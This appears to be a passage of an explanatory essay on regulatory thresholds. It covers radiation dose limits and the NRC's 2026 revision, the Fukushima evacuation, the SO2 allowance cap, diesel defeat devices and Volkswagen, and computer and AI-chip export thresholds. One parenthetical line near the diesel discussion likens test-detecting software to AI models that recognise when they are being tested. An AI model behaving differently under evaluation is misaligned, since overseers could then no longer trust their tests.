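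*Risk of cancer associated with low-dose radiation exposure* (Leuraud, Richardson and colleagues, 2021) compared the workers with the bomb survivors. It found similar risks per gray for solid cancer and little support for a curved relationship between dose and risk. This is evidence against the view that a dose is harmless if it is received slowly. *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure* (Haylock, Gillies and colleagues, 2018) followed 167,003 British workers for an average of 32 years and found a lower slope, 0.28 per sievert (interval 0.06 to 0.53). Many of these workers are also in INWORKS, so the two results are not independent.

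The worker studies don't rule out a threshold, but they suggest that any threshold is low. A 2020 review of low-dose studies, cited by the NRC, concluded that a threshold, if one exists, is no higher than 10 mSv.

The evidence for hormesis is weaker. *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis* describes reports of low cancer mortality around Misasa, a Japanese spa with high levels of radon, a radioactive gas. A later study compared residents by the radon level in their homes and found no difference. Places with high natural radiation also tend to be at high altitude, where the air is cleaner. *A message to Fukushima*, an article in favour of hormesis, cites lower cancer mortality among survivors with small doses, but reports that the difference from the control group was not significant.

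*Low dose radiation and cancer in A-bomb survivors* (Dropkin, 2007) reports evidence for the steeper curve. It analysed only survivors with doses up to 20 mSv and found a slope several orders of magnitude above the usual one. However, it fitted a separate delay between exposure and death for each type of cancer, from 12 years for the stomach to 44 for all solid cancers together, and fitting so many delays makes chance findings likely. The result is also hard to reconcile with INWORKS. If the slope at low doses were even 100 times the usual one, 20 mSv would raise cancer deaths by 84%. The INWORKS workers received about that dose on average, and the study found no increase that large.

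The evidence therefore supports LNT reasonably well down to about 100 mSv and to some extent below that. Under 10 mSv, LNT is an assumption, though no alternative model has better evidence.

### The limits and the duty to go below them

| Yearly limit | ICRP | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 20 mSv averaged over five years, and no more than 50 in any one year | 50 mSv |
| Members of the public | 1 mSv | 1 mSv |

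These limits leave out the doses patients receive in treatment and natural radiation, which averages about 2.4 mSv a year worldwide. In 1990, ICRP lowered its limit for workers from 50 mSv. The NRC declined to lower its own limit when it rewrote its rules in 1991, and declined again in 2012, when its staff suggested preparing a reduction.

Under LNT, neither figure divides safe doses from dangerous ones. A worker who received 20 mSv every year for 40 years would accumulate 0.8 sieverts, which at 5% per sievert means a 4% chance of dying from the radiation. At 50 mSv a year the chance would be 10%. In 1991 the NRC aimed to make radiation work about as risky as other jobs. But a single year at 50 mSv carries a 1 in 400 risk of death, while American workplaces have about one fatal injury a year for every 30,000 workers. Radiation work is therefore about as risky as other jobs only if most workers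 receive far less than the limit.

Regulators therefore pair the limit with a duty to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which ICRP calls optimisation. In Kaplow's terms, the limit is a rule and ALARA is a standard. The limit caps the risk to any one person regardless of the cost of compliance, while ALARA reduces total harm wherever that is cheap. With both in place, regulators do not have to know the exact dose at which harm begins.

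To decide what is reasonable, a plant can compare the cost of a precaution with the dose it saves. NRC guidance values each person-rem saved at $5,200. A rem is the older American unit, equal to 10 mSv, and a person-rem is one rem to one person. Suppose a shield would spare 20 workers 2 mSv each. That is 40 person-millisieverts, or 4 person-rem, worth $20,800. The plant should install the shield if it costs $15,000 but need not if it costs $30,000. When the NRC rejected petitions to abolish ALARA in 2021, it explained that compliance requires reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose.

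### Adding up small doses

The same multiplication yields predictions of deaths. *Collective dose* is the sum of the doses to everyone exposed, in person-sieverts. Multiplying it by 5% per sievert gives the expected number of fatal cancers:

| People exposed | Dose to each | Collective dose | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 mSv | 1,000 person-Sv | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 mSv | 1,000 person-Sv | 50 |
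| 1,000,000,000 | 0.001 mSv | 1,000 person-Sv | 50 |

Some evidence supports the estimate of 50 deaths in the top row. In the bottom row, each person receives about four hours' worth of natural radiation, and the calculation extends the line to a dose 100,000 times smaller than in the top row. If there were a threshold for harm at even 1% of the public limit, the estimate for the bottom row would be zero deaths instead of 50.

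ICRP publishes the coefficient but advises against using it this way. Its 2007 recommendations call it unreasonable to predict cancer deaths from trivial doses to large populations, because the result conceals large biological and statistical uncertainties and people tend to repeat the number without the caveats. ICRP does accept collective dose for comparing ways to protect a known group, as with the shield.

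If LNT is true, spreading the same total dose over more people does not reduce the number who die, so a regulator who ignores tiny doses could let a widespread pollutant kill people unnoticed. This is a real objection to the advice, but ICRP claims only that nobody knows the number of deaths well enough to quote it, not that the number is zero.

### The Fukushima evacuation

A dose criterion can also cause harm if the action it prompts is dangerous. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan began to fail after the tsunami of 11 March 2011, and by the next evening the government had ordered everyone within 20 km to leave. In April it added places further out where people might receive 20 mSv within a year. That is the bottom of the 20 to 100 mSv range that ICRP recommends for emergencies. More than 150,000 people left their homes, some without an order.

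Koichi Tanigawa and colleagues reported that more than 50 hospital and nursing-home patients died during or soon after the Fukushima evacuation, probably from cold, dehydration and lack of care. Shuhei Nomura and colleagues studied five nursing homes in the city of Minamisoma and found that the death rate among residents after they were moved was about 2.7 times the earlier rate. Fukushima prefecture has since attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the disaster's indirect effects, more than the earthquake and tsunami killed there directly. Long displacement contributed to many of these deaths, though the evacuation did not cause all of them.

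The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation estimated in 2013 that the Fukushima evacuation had spared adults in the evacuated areas up to about 50 mSv. If the risk of fatal cancer is 5% per sievert, avoiding 50 mSv lowers a person's chance of dying of cancer, usually decades later, by 0.25 percentage points. A frail 85-year-old gained almost nothing from leaving and faced a dangerous journey. A small child had more to gain, because a child's thyroid is more sensitive to radioactive iodine.

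The dose criterion was responsible for only part of this harm. Officials drew the 20 km circle before they had good dose measurements, when they could not rule out a much larger release, and better transport and nursing would have saved many of the patients. The criterion matters more for the people the government moved in April or kept away for years. It was based on the radiation they would avoid and left out how leaving would affect them. Because moving a hospital can harm its patients, the dose needed to justify it may be much higher than the dose that justifies installing a shield.

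### The American revision of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC, through Executive Order 14300, to reconsider both LNT and ALARA and to consider fixed, or "determinate", limits instead. The American Institute of Physics reported that the order described the existing model as lacking a "sound scientific basis". The Energy Department, which regulates its own reactors, has already dropped ALARA.

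The NRC published its proposal in July 2026. The agency considered a "go/no-go" system, in which a dose below the limit would need no further precautions, but rejected it because the evidence does not establish a safe threshold for cancer. It kept the linear model as the best available and left the basic dose limits unchanged. But it proposed to replace the ALARA standard in its regulations with a "graded approach", in which successive dose levels below the limit would trigger stricter precautions, such as extra shielding or planning, so that nobody exceeds the limit.

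The NRC's case against ALARA resembles the Montana Supreme Court's case against "reasonable and prudent" driving. Plant operators cannot tell when they have done enough, and inspectors may enforce the duty inconsistently. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, telling reporters, "We're just removing the ambiguity." Companies also spend much more to avoid each unit of dose than the NRC's own figure would justify. The agency adds that this spending can hold back nuclear power, which has its own benefits.

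Opponents reply that the NRC still accepts the linear no-threshold (LNT) model but ignores its implications. If risk is proportional to dose, cutting a worker's dose from 40 mSv to 10 mSv still prevents as much harm as before, but the proposed precautions aim only to keep workers under 50 mSv. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* stresses that the agency reaffirmed LNT in the same document. In the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), former Environmental Protection Agency staff say they want the proposal "entirely redone or abandoned".

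The limits are also less fixed than the agency's assurances suggest. Under the NRC proposal, workers could exceed some annual limits if they stayed within a multi-year total, and companies could apply case by case for higher limits for members of the public. The proposal would also relax the controls on what plants release into air and water. Existing plants could keep their current programmes, and Nieh expects little change at large reactors. The proposal may mainly affect how companies design new reactors.

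The NRC estimates total savings of about $10.5 million a year for industry and regulators, excluding benefits it could not quantify, such as faster reactor construction. At $5,200 per person-rem, an increase of about 2,000 person-rem a year would cancel those savings. That equals an extra 0.2 mSv a year for each of 100,000 workers, less than a tenth of their dose from natural sources. Whether dropping ALARA is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on the unquantified benefits and on whether companies keep reducing doses without a legal duty.

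The NRC could have kept the ALARA duty and given it a clear stopping point, such as by making its dollar figure binding, but the agency argues that merely clarifying ALARA would not bring a lasting change in practice. Public comments closed on 31 August, and as of 1 September the agency expected to publish a final rule on 17 February 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

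## Why did the cap on sulphur dioxide hold while limits on diesel exhaust were evaded?

Instruments can measure sulphur dioxide in a chimney and nitrogen oxides (NOx) in an exhaust pipe, but not an effective dose of radiation. Both gases help form fine particles that damage the lungs, and American law limits both. Congress phased in a national cap on sulphur dioxide from 1995, and almost every power station complied. But makers of diesel engines twice sold vehicles that met the NOx limit in the official test and far exceeded it on the road.

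### How the Acid Rain Program works

In the 1970s, the United States limited the concentration of sulphur dioxide in local air. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) reports that electric utilities responded by building more than 400 tall chimneys, many of them over 500 feet high. The chimneys lowered local readings by spreading the gas over a much wider area, and it came down as acid rain tens or hundreds of miles away.

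The Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990, limits the tons that power stations emit, so a taller chimney no longer helps a utility comply. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs it, and the archived guide EPA's *Acid Rain Program* sets out the procedure:

1. The EPA gives each generating unit a number of allowances every year, each of which permits one ton of emissions. The yearly total since 2000 has been 8.95 million, about half of what power stations emitted in 1980.
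2. Owners can sell spare allowances, buy more or save them for later years.
3. Instruments in the chimney measure the gas continuously, and every quarter the owner sends the EPA the hourly figures.
4. After the year ends, owners have 60 days to make sure they hold enough allowances. An owner who falls short pays $2,000 for each excess ton, adjusted for inflation, and must also give up an allowance for it.

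The EPA calculated a unit's allowances by multiplying its yearly fuel use in 1985–87 by a target rate of 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu), according to *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits* (Chan, Chupp and colleagues, 2017). A unit that had burned 20 trillion Btu of coal a year would get 12,000 allowances, enough to cover 24 million pounds of sulphur dioxide.

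Power plant owners could not save money by ignoring the cap, because the fine was higher than the price of allowances. Allowances sold for $273 a ton at the EPA's 2004 auction and peaked at a little over $1,200 in 2005. An owner without enough of them faced a fine of at least $2,000 a ton and still had to supply the missing allowances. Schmalensee and Stavins put compliance at nearly 100%. Adjustments for inflation have since raised the fine to about $5,053 a ton for 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *EPA Hikes Fines for Polluting Power Plants* (2025).

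### Emissions and costs

Power stations emitted 15.9 million tons of sulphur dioxide in 1990 and 10.2 million in 2004, although they generated 25% more electricity from coal. They reached the long-term goal of 8.95 million tons in 2007. They emitted 852,000 tons in 2022, 93% less than in 1995, according to EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report* (2024).

Sulphur dioxide emissions fell partly for reasons other than the cap. In 1976 and 1980 Congress freed railways to set their own rates, and the cost of shipping low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest then fell by more than half. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the cuts in the program's early years to cheaper rail freight. Much of the later fall in emissions came after the EPA had begun to plan or impose stricter rules on power stations.

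The cap no longer limits emissions. Sulphur dioxide from coal plants rose 18% in 2025, from about 597,000 tons to 705,000, according to E&E News' *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power*, but that is still less than a tenth of the cap. The 1990 law gave the EPA no power to lower the cap.

Trading allowances makes a cap cheaper to meet. Suppose two plants must each cut 3,000 tons, and a cut costs $100 a ton at the western plant and $500 a ton at the eastern one. If each makes its own cuts, they spend $1.8 million in total. If the western plant instead cuts 6,000 tons and sells 3,000 allowances to the eastern plant, the same total reduction costs $600,000.

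The savings are hard to estimate because that requires modelling what utilities would have done under a different law. Schmalensee and Stavins cite studies that put them at anywhere from 15% to 90% of the cost of more prescriptive rules. Chan and colleagues examined what 761 coal units did in 2002 and estimated a saving of $200 million that year, compared with holding every unit to the same emission rate. Their estimate leaves out the benefit of saving allowances for later, and they treat it as a minimum. Forecasts made in 2000 had put the savings between $784 million and $1.9 billion a year.

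However much trading saved, the benefits of the cuts far exceeded their costs. Schmalensee and Stavins report costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion a year and benefits of $59 billion to $116 billion. Congress had acted mainly to protect lakes and forests, which have recovered more slowly than scientists expected, but the quantity it capped also tracked a much larger harm. More than 95% of the estimated benefit comes from people breathing fewer fine particles, whose danger researchers documented mostly after the law had passed.

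### Where the pollution falls

A tonnage cap counts every ton equally, but a ton does more harm upwind of a city than upwind of empty land. In the example of the two plants, suppose each ton from the western plant does $1,000 of damage to health and each ton from the eastern plant does $3,000. After the trade, both plants comply and the national total is unchanged. The trade saves $1.2 million, but it moves 3,000 tons of pollution east, which adds a net $6 million of damage.

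Real trades partly followed this pattern. Henry, Muller and Mendelsohn (2011), in *The social cost of trading*, estimate that between 2000 and 2007 trading raised health damage by $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion a year, compared with each plant using only the allowances it was given. They estimate that trading saved $0.7 billion to $2.1 billion a year, so the extra damage may have cancelled most or all of the gain. Chan and colleagues estimate that trading added $2.1 billion of damage in 2002 because plants in the thinly populated West sold allowances to plants in the Midwest and East.

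Henry and colleagues find that trading did $1.5 billion to $1.9 billion more damage a year than a uniform emission rate would have, while Chan and colleagues find that it did $170 million less. The difference probably comes largely from what each comparison covers. Chan and colleagues apply the uniform rate only to their 761 older coal units and set it so that those units emit as much in total as they actually did. That total includes tons covered by allowances bought from elsewhere, so the comparison leaves out much of the shift in emissions from west to east.

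Even the $2.1 billion is only 1.8% of the damage that power stations' sulphur dioxide still caused in 2002, and it is small compared with the total benefit of the cap. Researchers have not found serious "hot spots" of concentrated pollution. Local air-quality limits probably helped prevent them, since these limits apply to a plant no matter how many allowances it owns.

A regulator could correct for location by weighting the trades. If the eastern plant had to buy three western allowances for each extra ton, total damage would stay the same. The plants would still want to trade, because three cuts in the west cost $300, less than the $500 for one cut in the east. Regulators in 1990 lacked the data to set such ratios. An article from the Cato Institute reports damage estimates for each of about 10,000 American pollution sources, so the data now exist.

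The location of emissions also helped to end the national market. When the EPA tried to tighten the cap, North Carolina and others sued. The Clean Air Act requires each state to keep its emissions from spoiling another state's air, and unlimited trading across state lines could not guarantee that. An appeals court struck down the plan in July 2008, and the price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 in a day. The EPA later set separate caps for each state, and a national allowance sold for 56 cents at its 2012 auction.

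### Truck engines that ran differently on the highway

An American maker of truck engines needs a certificate from the EPA before it can sell a model. To get one in the 1990s, the maker tested a representative engine in a laboratory and sent in the results. The limit was 4.0 grams of NOx per brake horsepower-hour, a unit of work. Heavy Duty Trucking noted in its report on the later settlements that the test simulated stop-and-go city driving. Long-distance trucks, however, do much of their driving at steady highway speeds.

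In *United States of America v. Caterpillar, Inc*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia summarised the EPA's claim that, between 1987 and 1998, diesel engine makers sold engines with computers that changed the timing of fuel injection on the highway. The EPA said this saved fuel but produced two to three times the permitted NOx, and that the computers kept the original timing during the laboratory test, so the results looked normal.

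The Clean Air Act already banned "defeat devices", which the regulations defined as design features that weaken emission controls in conditions a driver can reasonably expect to meet. Engine makers also had to disclose any feature that changed emissions outside the laboratory. The companies answered that the rules did not clearly forbid their timing strategies. An article from the Independent Institute defends them by arguing that the engines met the EPA's standards when the EPA's own test measured them. The engines did meet the numerical limit on the test, but the ban on defeat devices also covered normal driving, which for long-haul trucks means highway driving. No court decided whether the rules forbade the timing strategies.

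In October 1998, seven companies agreed to pay more than $1 billion, including $83.4 million in penalties, in a settlement covering 1.3 million engines, according to EPA's *Caterpillar, Inc. Diesel Engines Settlement*. They did not admit liability. Removing the devices at once would have made the engines unsaleable, so the government let the companies keep selling the old designs until October 2002. From then on, their new engines had to meet a limit of 2.5 grams, fifteen months earlier than the law required. Caterpillar and Detroit Diesel later asked the court for more time, and the judge refused.

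The same case suggests how strong the temptation to evade the limit was. The EPA estimated that cutting one of these engines' actual emissions from 6.0 grams to 2.5 would raise fuel use by 2.5% and cost the owner $3,620 over the truck's life. Part of that cost is due to the stricter limit, but it is still large compared with the penalty of about $64 an engine. Coglianese and Nash put the excess pollution at more than a million tons of NOx and report that it may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths.

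In July 2026 the EPA proposed amending the stricter NOx standards for trucks that it had adopted in 2023, and adding penalties that makers could pay to sell engines that miss them. Eight environmental groups argue, in comments published by NRDC (2026), that the changes would undo much of the expected reduction in emissions. Such penalties serve a different purpose from the fine for excess sulphur dioxide. When the EPA set them for truck engines in 2002, it matched them to the cost of compliance, so that companies would gain no advantage by paying instead of complying.

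### Volkswagen

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests. It switched the emission controls fully on during a test and reduced them in normal driving. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* counts about 590,000 such cars, including some Audis and Porsches. Those with 2.0-litre engines emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx on the road, and those with 3.0-litre engines up to nine times.

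A car's software can detect a laboratory test quite easily, because the car stays in place on rollers and its driven wheels turn while the others may stay still. The European Commission's research centre warned of this possibility in 2013. Volkswagen had chosen a cheaper way of removing NOx than some rivals used, and its engineers could not make that method meet the American limit without giving up the fuel economy they wanted.

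Outsiders discovered the problem by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research charity, hired a team at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) reported that the contract was worth about $69,000. The ICCT expected the cars to pass and hoped to show Europeans that diesels could be clean.

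Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, used portable instruments to measure emissions from three diesel cars on five city, highway and mountain routes in California. The Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit of 0.043 grams per kilometre, and the Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW stayed at or below the limit except on the mountain route, where it emitted about ten times the limit. When California's air regulator put both Volkswagens through the official laboratory test, they emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre, well within the limit.

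These results did not prove cheating, since the team had tested only three cars and even the BMW did badly on hills. But the engines were already warm on the road, which should have made them cleaner than in a test that begins with a cold start. On a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, the Passat averaged six times the limit, yet it met the limit on flat stretches at a steady highway speed, so its equipment could evidently control NOx under some road conditions.

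Regulators pressed Volkswagen for an explanation for over a year. In September 2015, the company admitted that the cars' software had a second set of engine settings used only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. In 2016 it agreed to pay up to $14.7 billion to settle civil claims, and in January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. *Beyond a One-Time Scandal* (Schmidt, 2016) reports that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, most of them in Europe.

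The harm to Americans was small relative to these sums. *Public Health Impact and Economic Costs of Volkswagen's Lack of Compliance* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) estimates that a year's excess NOx from the American cars would cause between 5 and 50 early deaths. The truck makers paid far less, though they did much more damage.

### Air bags and the average man

A test can also mislead regulators when every company is honest. Early American air-bag rules used a test dummy the size of an average man, so makers designed the bags to inflate fast enough to stop a body of that size. The bags protected many people, but The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* reports that they also killed children and small adults in front seats in otherwise minor crashes.

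Air bags behaved the same way in real crashes as in laboratory tests. The fault was that the tests used only one size of dummy, so the government could fix the rule by adding other sizes. Adding more test cycles would not have stopped Volkswagen, because software that can recognise one cycle can be written to recognise several.

The truck engines fall between these cases. Their makers exploited a test that left out steady highway driving, but they also programmed the engines to switch settings when running outside the test conditions.

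### Europe's road tests

Excess diesel emissions in Europe extended beyond Volkswagen. In 2011 the Commission's research centre reported that recent diesel cars emitted an average of 0.62 grams of NOx per kilometre on the road, when the limit was 0.18. ICCT (2014) found a similar gap in data from 15 newer diesel cars, covering 6,400 km of driving. Members of the group advising the Commission on road tests supplied most of that data. ICCT (2017) estimated that, across eleven large vehicle markets, diesel cars and vans emitted on average 2.3 times the limits in real use, and trucks and buses 1.45 times. Much of this excess required no illegal software, because the old European laboratory cycle was so gentle that a maker could pass it with controls that did little in ordinary traffic.

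The European Union began to require on-road tests with portable instruments in 2016 and gave them binding limits in September 2017, starting with new models. A car may exceed the laboratory limit on the road by a set multiple, called a *conformity factor*:

permitted road emissions = laboratory limit × conformity factor

The laboratory limit for diesel cars is now 80 milligrams per kilometre. The first factor multiplying this limit was 2.1, which allowed 168 milligrams. The factor fell to 1.43 for new models in 2020, allowing 114 milligrams, and later to 1.1, allowing 88 milligrams.

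Portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones, which justifies some tolerance but not a factor of 2.1. That figure was mostly a concession to give carmakers time to redesign their vehicles. Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factor in court, arguing that the Commission had in effect loosened a limit set by legislators. They won in 2018, but a higher court overturned the ruling in 2022 because the cities had no standing to sue.

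Diesel cars approved under the road test have generally emitted much less NOx in real driving than earlier models, and many stay below even the laboratory limit. But a trip counts only if the temperature, altitude and driving style fall within set ranges, and a car may emit more outside them.

### What the sulphur cap had that the diesel limits lacked

In *The Law of the Test* (2017), Coglianese and Nash argue from the diesel cases that the freedom companies have under a performance standard to find cheaper ways to cut pollution also lets them find cheaper ways to pass the test. Since a company knows its product better than the regulator does, the regulator has to anticipate how companies might respond and keep looking for signs of evasion. Coglianese and Nash think the EPA could have foreseen Volkswagen's evasion, since it had already seen evasion with truck engines in the 1990s.

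The sulphur cap shows that freedom of method need not lead to evasion. It is also a performance standard, and a looser one than the diesel limits, since an owner can install equipment, change fuel, run the plant less or simply buy allowances. The differences are in the measurement:

| | Sulphur dioxide cap | Diesel limits before road tests | Early air-bag rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does someone measure? | Continuously | In a short test before sale | In a crash test |
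| Who measures? | The plant's owner, under EPA rules | Mostly the maker | Mostly the maker |
| Can the product detect the test? | There is no separate test | Yes | It has no reason to |
| What is the number? | Tons of the pollutant | Grams of the pollutant | Forces on a dummy |

Two of these rows do little to explain the evasion. The diesel limits applied to the pollutant itself, as the sulphur cap does, so regulating a quantity close to the harm did not prevent evasion. Companies also did most of the measuring in both programs. Independent measurement helped expose Volkswagen's evasion when researchers tested its cars on the road, but power stations complied while reporting their own emissions.

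Timing explains much more. A power station has no moment at which it can behave well for the inspector and badly afterwards, because the instrument records every hour. To cheat, the owner would have to falsify the readings, and the EPA checks for that by certifying the monitors and requiring regular quality tests. If a monitor fails, the owner has to fill the gap by a set procedure, not with a convenient guess. A car faces a short test that looks unlike ordinary driving, and its software can exploit the difference. (AI models that recognise when someone is testing them raise the same difficulty.)

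Continuous measurement also makes a modest fine effective. If cheating saves a company $1,000 per car and the chance of discovery is 5%, the fine must exceed $20,000 per car to make cheating unprofitable, but only $1,000 if discovery is certain. Volkswagen's 2016 civil settlement came to nearly $30,000 for each of the roughly half a million cars it covered, but a penalty of that size could not deter managers who expected nobody to find out.

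The cap probably held partly because of measurement and partly because sulphur dioxide was cheap to control. Low-sulphur coal was falling in price, and a plant owner who found cuts too expensive could legally buy someone else's. Volkswagen had no such legal alternative for a car that could not meet the limit. Nobody has tested how well the cap would have held if compliance had cost as much as redesigning an engine.

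Regulators cannot copy the sulphur program for every technology. The Acid Rain Program covers a few thousand large, stationary units, and a power station can afford a monitor and staff to maintain it. Laboratory-grade instruments on millions of cars would cost far more per ton of pollution tracked, so European regulators settled for testing a sample of cars on real roads.

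## What happens when technology outgrows a threshold or is designed to fall below it?

The national cap on sulphur dioxide stopped constraining power stations because they came to emit far less than it allowed. Limits on computer exports, by contrast, became too strict as computers got faster. For decades the United States has used a numerical threshold to decide which computers need an export licence, and officials had to keep raising it so that ordinary office computers would not need one. Since 2022, the chipmaker Nvidia has designed products to fall just below the threshold.

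### From supercomputers to desktops

Until the mid-1980s, the United States controlled nearly all computer sales to communist countries. That became impractical once companies around the world were selling millions of personal computers, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department began exempting some models. It still wanted to control supercomputers, so it had to define them.

In 1991 the United States and Japan agreed to require safeguards on exports of any computer above 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Engineers calculate this figure from a machine's hardware, without running a program on it. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the US government, describes how quickly manufacturers' computers exceeded the limit. In 1993 an employee of Silicon Graphics, which made workstations for film effects, asked President Clinton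 to lift the controls because her company's products were now above the limit.

The table gives the main steps. The first two figures are the official definition of a supercomputer, and the rest are the levels above which exports to countries such as China and Russia needed a licence.

| Year | Threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 (2,000 for military buyers) |
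| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in under eleven years, doubling about once a year. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a briefing for Congress, report that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. That is at least 30 times the speed that defined a supercomputer in 1991.

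### The lower bound of controllability

Goodman and colleagues proposed that a threshold for controlling computers can work only if some dangerous use needs a very fast machine, a hostile country has the skill to pursue that use, and governments can keep that country from getting one.

The *lower bound of controllability* is the speed of the fastest computer that a hostile country can get despite the controls, either by building it or by buying it in a market with too many dealers for anyone to track the buyers. Setting the threshold below this speed burdens exporters without denying hostile countries anything more. The upper bound depends on the dangerous uses that need faster computers than that. The threshold has to stay below the speed required by the least demanding of these uses, or the rule won't cover some computers that can run it. A threshold isn't worth having if every dangerous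 use can run on freely sold computers.

Goodman and colleagues estimated that the lower bound was 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995, based on how small each computer was, how many its maker produced, how many dealers sold it and how easily an owner could expand it. One group of military research uses began at about 7,000 MTOPS. Another group, which included battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. A threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 could therefore work in 1995. But Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

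The gap between the bounds shrinks from both sides. Freely sold machines get faster, and any given task needs less computing as programmers find better methods. New uses that need more computing can widen it again, but only if they matter enough to justify a control. American engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS, so by 1995 a rival air force could easily buy enough computing for that job. (It would still have needed the factories to build the plane.)

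The government adopted much of this reasoning in 1996, when it raised the limit for civilian buyers in China and Russia to 7,000 MTOPS. Computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, according to *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by GAO, which audits the government for Congress. GAO also objected that the Stanford study offered little evidence that the faster machines were uncontrollable. The criticism is fair, because Goodman and colleagues themselves called controllability partly subjective, and exporters have an interest in calling their products impossible to control. A follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), found the controls still viable but much weaker than before.

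Buyers could also exceed the threshold by linking computers that each fell below it. By 1999, engineers had built clusters of ordinary computers that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, while the limit announced in August 2000 was 28,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective because of such clusters and included a photograph of one at a research centre in India, a country subject to the limit. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, pointed out that a cluster was harder to run than to build, because its owner had to schedule jobs and move data without a vendor's software. A skilled team could still use a cluster, though it was not a full substitute for a supercomputer.

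### The replacement of MTOPS

By 2004, the threshold was too low and MTOPS itself was a poor measure. It counted short calculations of the kind used in sound and video, which cheap processors did very well, so it could overstate a computer's scientific power by a factor of two. It also did not distinguish stacks of ordinary processors from vector computers, specialised machines that apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers and were more useful for weapons work.

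The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced the metric in April 2006. The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports. Its new formula, which about 40 countries had agreed on, counts only calculations on long (64-bit) numbers and weights them by type of machine:

adjusted peak performance = trillions of operations per second × weight

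The formula multiplies speed, in trillions of operations per second, by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The new limit was 0.75, so a vector computer reached it at 0.83 trillion, while a cluster of ordinary processors could go to 2.5 trillion. Officials again applied the lower-bound argument, choosing 0.75 partly because China already had clusters of about that capacity.

A 1997 law had slowed such changes by requiring the president to justify each increase in a report to Congress and then wait, at first six months and later 60 days. In January 2001 Clinton said that no meaningful standard for controlling computers existed and that he favoured ending the controls, but he kept them because the law required it. The reports to Congress also achieved little. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) noted that the case for 190,000 MTOPS focused on which computers were available, and GAO's *President's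 Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the case for the new metric also fell short of what the law required.

### Chips built to fit under the line

In October 2022 the bureau restricted exports of AI chips to keep them out of China's weapons and surveillance programmes. A chip needed a licence if its processing speed was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Processing speed was measured in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip worked on. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, at 4,992 and 600.

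Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed but a link of 400 gigabytes per second. It later made a similar version of the faster H100, called the H800. The table gives approximate figures for the main versions of these chips and two later ones.

| Chip | Processing score | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 |
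| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 |

The rationale for the limit on links was that developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a slower link leaves the chips idle some of the time. But engineers can arrange the work so that the chips communicate less. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model, one of the best of its day, on 2,048 H800s.

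The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link speed in October 2023 and introduced two new measures:

- *total processing performance* (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bit length
- *performance density* = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

If the rule limited only TPP, a company could avoid it by dividing one large chip into several small ones, each under the limit, which the customer could wire together. The rule also limits density, so it still covers a small chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres, which has a density of 6.7.

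A chip sold for data centres needs a licence if it meets any of these conditions:

1. a TPP of at least 4,800
2. a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
3. a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

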